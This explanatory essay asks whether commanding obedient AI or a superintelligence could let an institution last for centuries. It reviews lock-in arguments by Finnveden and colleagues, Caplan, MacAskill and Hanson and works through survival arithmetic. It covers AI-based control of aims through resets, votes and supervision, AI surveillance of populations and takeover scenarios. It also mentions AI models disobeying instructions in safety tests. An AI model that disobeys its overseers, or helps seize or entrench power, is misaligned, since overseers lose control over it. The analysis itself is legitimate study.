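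A fixed term works only if someone can make the holder leave. For about 300 years, the Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies, and dozens of them stepped down within the required six months. The office fell out of use after 202 BCE. Sulla, who had marched an army on Rome, revived it in 82 BCE without a time limit, though he later resigned. Julius Caesar, who had won a civil war, became dictator for life in 44 BCE.

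## Whether command of a superintelligence breaks the historical pattern

Sulla and Caesar could seize Rome because their soldiers followed them against the republic. If an institution's army consisted of obedient machines, no general could turn it against the institution. Several writers have argued, partly for this reason, that advanced AI could let an institution last far longer than any past state, dynasty or constitution.

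*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the most detailed version of the argument. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Lock-in means that some important feature of the long-term future has become very unlikely to change. The paper concludes that institutions built on AGI could pursue almost any chosen aims for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

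### Four causes of past instability

Finnveden and colleagues list four reasons why past governments didn't last, and explain how each could disappear.

Foreign powers overthrow governments. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because Germany lost a war. Foreigners can also change a country without conquering it. Japan had almost completely stopped using guns, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government, or an institution with overwhelming military power, would have no foreign rivals to fear. AI could help an institution reach that position, but one with equally powerful rivals would still face these foreign threats.

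Leaders also age and die, and their successors may want something different. In a democracy the voters change too. AI systems don't age, and spare copies would survive an accident or an assassination. AI might also speed up medical research enough to stop people from ageing. Finnveden and colleagues are unsure how much stopping ageing would matter, partly because Sandberg estimates that it would add only four years to a dictator's average time in power.

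New technology can favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would stop once there was nothing left to invent. Even before then, a dominant institution should be safe, because no single invention is likely to help a powerless group enough to overcome it.

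The last cause is rebellion from inside. Sometimes a government's own supporters, such as its soldiers, turn against it or stand aside while others do. Automating the army, the police and the civil service would remove these supporters. Rebels sometimes win even when the supporters stay loyal, but that would be almost impossible against a government with vastly more power than its population.

### How AI could preserve an institution's aims

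An institution could survive all of this and still drift from its purpose. To prevent that, Finnveden and colleagues propose storing the founders' aims in minds as well as in documents. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a technology they never saw. With AGI, an institution could keep a digital copy of a founder's brain, or an AI system that had discussed hundreds of hard cases with the founders. For each new dilemma, the institution would start a fresh copy and ask it for a ruling. In Norway in 1884, for example, copies of the men who wrote the constitution could have ruled on whether the king was still choosing his ministers himself if he had to accept parliament's choices.

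Digital error correction would keep the stored minds intact. The simplest method is to keep several copies and replace any damaged part with the version most of them share. The chance that random damage affects a majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. Storing them on different continents prevents a single fire or earthquake from destroying them all. A computer can protect calculations in the same way, by running each step several times and using the most common result. For the same overall risk of error, a trillion steps need only about twice as much hardware at any moment as a million steps.

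Error correction can't prevent a change of aims that results from learning. An AI system that runs part of an economy has to keep learning about the world, and its aims might shift as it does. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several safeguards:

- The institution could frequently reset its systems to an earlier state that it had tested thoroughly.
- For an important decision, it could start many copies of the original mind, brief each one differently and take a majority vote.
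- Systems that had learned little since the founding could supervise those that had learned a lot, and block dangerous actions.
- It could keep its systems away from any argument that tended to change their aims, even if that meant halting progress in philosophy.

If each copy independently has a 1% chance of giving a corrupted verdict, a majority of nine copies would be wrong only about once in 80 million decisions. But the errors are not independent if one unsettling fact would sway all nine, so the copies' briefings have to differ.

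AI would also enforce the institution's decisions. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength or escaping into space. At the extreme, it could assign one AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or nearly $88,000 a year for each person watched. If prices fell sixfold per decade, the slowest rate in the historical range they cite, the yearly cost per person would be about $2,400 after 20 years.

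### What the argument assumes

Finnveden and colleagues draw a conclusion about what would be feasible and mostly leave aside how likely it is to happen. They consider the arguments about storing aims and defending a dominant institution solid. They are less certain that developers can make AI systems pursue the intended aims and keep pursuing them, though they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift. They are most confident that an institution could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stopping all economic and technological progress.

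They also assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the institution and give it the means to defend itself. An institution that commands one country's superintelligence while other countries have their own doesn't meet this condition.

The argument has a gap in the early years, at least for a 500-year plan. Finnveden and colleagues accept that very stable institutions might not be possible as soon as AGI exists, since the stabilising technology could take longer to develop. They suggest that an institution could first make itself safe for a few decades and then gradually extend that to centuries. During those first decades, it might be about as fragile as past institutions.

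Their argument also requires only AI of roughly human ability, which makes it easier to check whether the AI has the right aims. Many of the tests they describe rely on testers who are at least as competent as the system. Human testers would be much less competent than a superintelligence, so the tests would be less reliable if the founders relied on one.

### Totalitarian successions

The economist Bryan Caplan had reached a related conclusion 15 years earlier, with an argument that didn't depend on AI. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he asks whether totalitarian regimes, which try to control almost every part of people's lives, were bound to be short-lived. Nazi Germany had no serious opposition at home and fell to foreign armies. The Soviet Union and Maoist China changed course because of who succeeded Stalin and Mao. After Stalin died in 1953,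 Nikita Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers and killed far fewer people than Stalin had. Mao died in 1976, and Deng Xiaoping soon began to return farming to private hands.

Caplan argues that these systems collapsed because new leaders were unwilling to keep accepting the harm of maintaining them, not because the systems didn't work. Stalin and Mao were secure while they were starving millions of people, and the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good. He thinks the new leaders changed their minds mainly because of contact with richer and freer countries, which senior officials were especially likely to see for themselves. A regime could close its borders to keep its future leaders loyal, but it would then fall behind its rivals and might eventually lose a war to them.

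A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma, because it would have no rivals to fall behind and no better-off neighbours for its officials to envy. Caplan also expects technology to help with successions. Brain scans might identify secret sceptics before they reached the top, and longer lives for leaders would make successions rarer. He expects better surveillance of the public to help less, because the public didn't end these regimes.

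Caplan put a 5% chance on a totalitarian world government emerging within 1,000 years and then lasting at least another 1,000. He would raise that to 25% if the number of countries fell to one, and lower it to 0.1% if the number didn't fall. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts the risk much lower than 5% because most long-lasting totalitarian regimes wouldn't last forever. But Caplan estimated the chance of a regime lasting at least 1,000 years, not forever, so this objection doesn't apply to his estimate.

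A more serious problem is that he has so few cases. As he says himself, the Soviet bloc regimes were so closely connected that their collapse counts as roughly one observation.

### Persistent path-dependence

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill responds to the objection that societies have always changed and so will keep changing. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest. In his view, societies have kept changing because people died before they could control what came after them, and because rivals, inventions and mistakes upset their plans. AI could remove all of these causes of change within decades.

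Most of MacAskill's mechanisms are close to those of Finnveden and colleagues, but some go further. Rulers could create a population, mostly of AI systems, that approved of them from the start and so never needed watching. People might alter their own minds to make their political or religious beliefs unshakeable. Defence could also become so much easier than attack that several powers would each last indefinitely without any ruling the world. That would weaken the requirement that one institution dominate, although MacAskill acknowledges that defenders' past advantages were temporary.

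He also describes a "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a government secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Six such stages take it past 600 years. At the rate for Ciliberti's empires, the risk over ten years is about 3.3%. If each stage carried that same risk, the government would have an 82% chance of getting through all six. If each stage carried a 10% risk, the chance would be 53%.

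Past rulers had strong reasons to entrench themselves in this way, yet Chinese dynasties faced almost the same yearly risk of falling however long they had ruled. The idea therefore depends on AI giving rulers tools that no emperor had. That is plausible, but the doubling is an assumption.

MacAskill's thesis also requires less than a plan for a commanding institution does, because he cares more about whether values persist than whether a particular regime does. If the United States led the world into the age of AGI and built liberal ideas into AI systems that enforced the law, he would count that as a success for the framers of its constitution, even if later generations had changed the constitution a great deal. A plan that needs one institution to stay in command would fail if the institution lost command, even if its founders' values shaped the future for centuries.

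In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill estimates a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development, will begin within ten years. This estimate covers when the technology might arrive, not how long an institution that used it would last.

### Removing one cause at a time

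We can test these arguments by splitting the hazard by cause. If the causes are independent, their hazards add up to the total, so removing a cause subtracts its hazard from the total. The table starts from the hazard rate for the empires Ciliberti studied.

| Share of the hazard removed | Mean lifespan | Survive 100 years | Survive 300 years | Survive 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 298 years | 71% | 37% | 19% |
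| 55% | 662 years | 86% | 64% | 47% |
| 80% | 1,490 years | 94% | 82% | 71% |
| 94% | about 5,000 years | 98% | 94% | 90% |

If AI removed 80% of the historical risk of failure, a ruling institution would still have a nearly 30% chance of failing within 500 years. For a 90% chance of lasting that long, AI would have to remove about 94% of the risk.

The 55% row shows what might happen if AI prevented every coup, foreign intervention and popular revolt, which together caused about 55% of regime endings in Djuve and colleagues' data. Applying that share to empires is a guess, because nobody has published a similar breakdown for Ciliberti's list.

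Officeholders at least partly guided most of the remaining 45% of regime changes. Some of these were colonies gaining self-rule, which has no clear parallel here. If half of the 45% were irrelevant for such reasons, the other half would make up 29% of the relevant endings, and the chance of lasting 500 years would rise from 47% to 61%. To reach 90% from the 55% row, AI would have to prevent about 86% of the remaining 45%, most of which people in power chose or helped to bring about.

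Because regimes in that dataset ended at a high rate, 5% to 6% a year, cutting that rate by 55% would extend their half-life from 12–14 years to only about 26–31.

Benedictine abbeys are a more favourable comparison. Outside force closed 79 of the 125 that ended. About 72% would last 500 years if outside force closed none, but mismanagement, takeovers, conversions and voluntary closures continued at the old rate.

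Subtracting causes in this way probably overstates the benefit, because the causes aren't fully independent. Invaders often attack states that are already weak. If AI had protected such a state from invasion, it might soon have fallen to civil war instead.

### When people give the orders

Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution in which AI can do all the essential work, including deciding what the founders' aims require. If a human governing body instead commands an obedient AI, the institution's servants won't rebel, but its members can still quarrel, die or change their minds, and the AI will enforce whatever they decided last.

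| Past cause of instability | If AI runs the institution | If people command the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Disappears if the institution dominates the world | Disappears on the same condition |
| Ageing and death | AI systems don't age | Members need successors, unless medicine ends ageing |
| Technology and new values | Stored minds keep applying the original aims | Members can adopt new values and give new orders |
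| Internal rebellion | The institution needs no human supporters | Soldiers can't rebel, but members can fight over who gives orders |

Caplan's examples belong in the right-hand column. An obedient superintelligence would have carried out Stalin's purges in the 1930s and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the 1980s. It would also have helped the nobles of Venice to abolish their republic in 1797, if they had still wanted to. (With a superintelligence, they might not have been afraid of Napoleon.)

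AI could make successions safer. It could advise the members on candidates, detect lies and count votes honestly, which might bring each handover close to the 99.5% safety that a 300-year plan needs. But the current leaders would decide what to screen candidates for, and they might favor loyalty to themselves over loyalty to the founders' purpose. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) points out more generally that keeping AI under human control doesn't settle who controls the people in charge of it.

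Founders could narrow the gap by ordering the superintelligence to refuse any command that breaks the charter. MacAskill describes a constitution that AGI enforces in this way, with the original system reloaded to check how later ones apply the text. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court. Such a system would have stopped Getúlio Vargas from annulling Brazil's constitution in 1937, but not the later presidents who had their term limits amended lawfully.

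Flexible constitutions seem to have lasted longer partly because leaders had less reason to discard them. If enforcement made it impossible to discard the charter, a rigid charter might last just as long.

If the institution were completely rigid, later members would have no lawful way to correct the founders' mistakes. Finnveden and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an institution resists every change except those made through a chosen process, such as a democratic vote. The remaining risk is what members might do through that process, and the record of lawful amendments suggests they could change a lot over 500 years.

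### How the risk could rise

Commanding a superintelligence could also create dangers that past institutions didn't face. One is that people could have more to gain by seizing power. In Blaydes and Chaney's model, soldiers revolt if their chance of success is greater than their share of the country's wealth. AI should lower that chance, but it may lower their share too. Carvalho argues that capable AI and robots would end the mutual dependence between elites and workers, because a country's output and military strength would no longer depend on its people. In the model, anyone whose share fell to 1% would gain on average from a plot with a 2% chance of success.

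The model assumes that people care only about their average wealth. If everyone were very rich, most people would probably not risk a comfortable life for a small chance of ruling the world. But a few people might take that risk, and they would be enough to stage a coup.

Seizing power might take even fewer people than before. A usurper used to depend on thousands of soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse to follow him. OpenAI's board gave way in 2023 because it needed its staff, who had threatened to leave. A board with an obedient AI workforce could have ignored that threat, but so could anyone who had taken over the board. Whoever gained the authority to give orders, whether by fraud, blackmail or hacking, would gain control of the whole workforce at once.

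Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need. They wonder whether some hacks could cause worldwide problems when power is centralised but not when it is spread out. They also note that a central source of rulings on the institution's aims creates a single point of failure. They suggest using several sources and settling any disagreements between them before anyone acts.

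A small new risk could undo much of the benefit. If AI removed 80% of the historical hazard but added a 0.1% annual risk of someone seizing command, an institution's chance of lasting 500 years would fall from 71% to 43%.

Events could also speed up. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AI can think much faster than people, which would accelerate the social processes and technological progress that largely cause wars and shifts of power. If ten years' worth of politics happened in every calendar year, an institution with a mean lifespan of 298 years would instead last about 30 years on average. Its chance of lasting a century would be 3.5%, and its chance of lasting five centuries less than one in ten million. To have a 90% chance of lasting 500 years at that speed, it would need AI to remove about 99.4% of the historical risk instead of 94%.

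A tenfold increase in every danger is too pessimistic, because some dangers, such as droughts and the aging of human leaders, wouldn't speed up. The fast period might also be short. If it lasted 20 years and all risk then ended, as MacAskill's roulette comparison suggests it might, the institution would face 200 years' worth of risk and have a 51% chance of surviving. Finnveden and colleagues see the prospect of such turmoil as a reason leaders would invest in stability early, if only to stay safe during their own lifetimes.

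### Hanson's objections

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last indefinitely, but people keep changing it, and it works less well as it ages.

Finnveden and colleagues gave a partial answer a year later. They accept that an AI system's values might not be separate from the rest of its thinking, so they propose resets, votes and supervision rather than relying on immortality alone. Old software usually fails because the systems around it have changed, and a dominant institution could slow those changes or keep the old systems running. But this answer works only for an institution run by AI. The members of a human council that commands a superintelligence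 can't be reset to how they were at its founding, and such a council is the kind of organisation Hanson had in mind.

Hanson also doubts that any one power will take over the world. He thinks immortal beings could go on competing with one another, and that only a sudden leap by a single AI system, which he considers unlikely, could produce a takeover. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this objection by assuming that most of the world's powers agree to set up the institution. MacAskill replied more directly in 2025, though without naming Hanson, arguing that if AI capabilities grow faster and faster, even a small lead could soon become decisive for a country, an alliance or a single AI system. Caplan sides with Hanson, because he thought modern communications would make it very hard for the first country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to keep it to itself long enough to take over.

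Hanson's last objection is to the proposal in MacAskill's book for institutions that would limit competition between countries so that humanity had time to reflect on its values. Hanson argues that a central power strong enough to do this could itself lock in bad values. Caplan makes a similar argument against world government. If they are right, the dominance that would protect the founders' institution from rivals would also leave nobody able to correct it.

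### A weighted estimate

All of these arguments depend on the superintelligence obeying. In 2023, Finnveden and colleagues wrote that nobody had solved the alignment problem, the problem of controlling what advanced AI systems do and intend. As of 2026, AI models sometimes disobey instructions in safety tests. Later systems might obey reliably, but nobody has yet demonstrated a system that does.

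A forecaster who is unsure whether the historical pattern would break can average the two cases. Let w be the weight on the claim that it breaks, and suppose that the institution then has a 90% chance of lasting 500 years. If the pattern holds, the chance is 19%, as for Ciliberti's empires. The overall chance is:

0.90w + 0.19(1 − w)

With w = 0.2, the chance is 0.18 + 0.152, or about 33%. With w = 0.5, it is 0.45 + 0.095, or about 55%. It exceeds 50% only when w is above about 0.44.

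One way to choose w is to multiply the probabilities of three conditions. The superintelligence has to be reliably obedient, the institution has to be safe from rivals, and something has to stop the institution's members from changing its purpose or taking command from one another. If each condition has a 60% chance, given the ones before it, w is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.2. For w to be 0.5, each would need a chance of about 79%.

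A value of 0.5 is defensible for an institution that AI runs, if one accepts Finnveden and colleagues' argument and expects the world's powers to agree. A value of 0.2 seems more reasonable, and possibly generous, for a human body that commands an obedient AI, because the argument doesn't cover the decisions of the body's own members. Strong evidence for a higher value would include a long record of capable AI systems refusing unlawful orders and obeying lawful ones, or a treaty that AI had enforced against a government that wanted to break it.

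The formula leaves out cases in which AI makes command less likely to last. If the superintelligence disobeys, the institution has almost no chance of keeping command for 500 years. Much faster political change would lower the chance nearly as much. Giving such outcomes a weight of 0.3 lowers the overall chance from 33% to about 28% when w is 0.2, and from 55% to about 49% when w is 0.5.

The choice of comparison still matters when w is low. If the institution would otherwise have lasted only as long as a Chinese dynasty, 0.19 becomes 0.006. The result then falls from 33% to 18% for w = 0.2, but only from 55% to 45% for w = 0.5.

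A century of survival wouldn't settle the question either. An institution would have a 98% chance of surviving its first 100 years if the pattern had broken and a 71% chance if it hadn't. Someone who started with w = 0.2 should raise it only to about 0.26 after that century.
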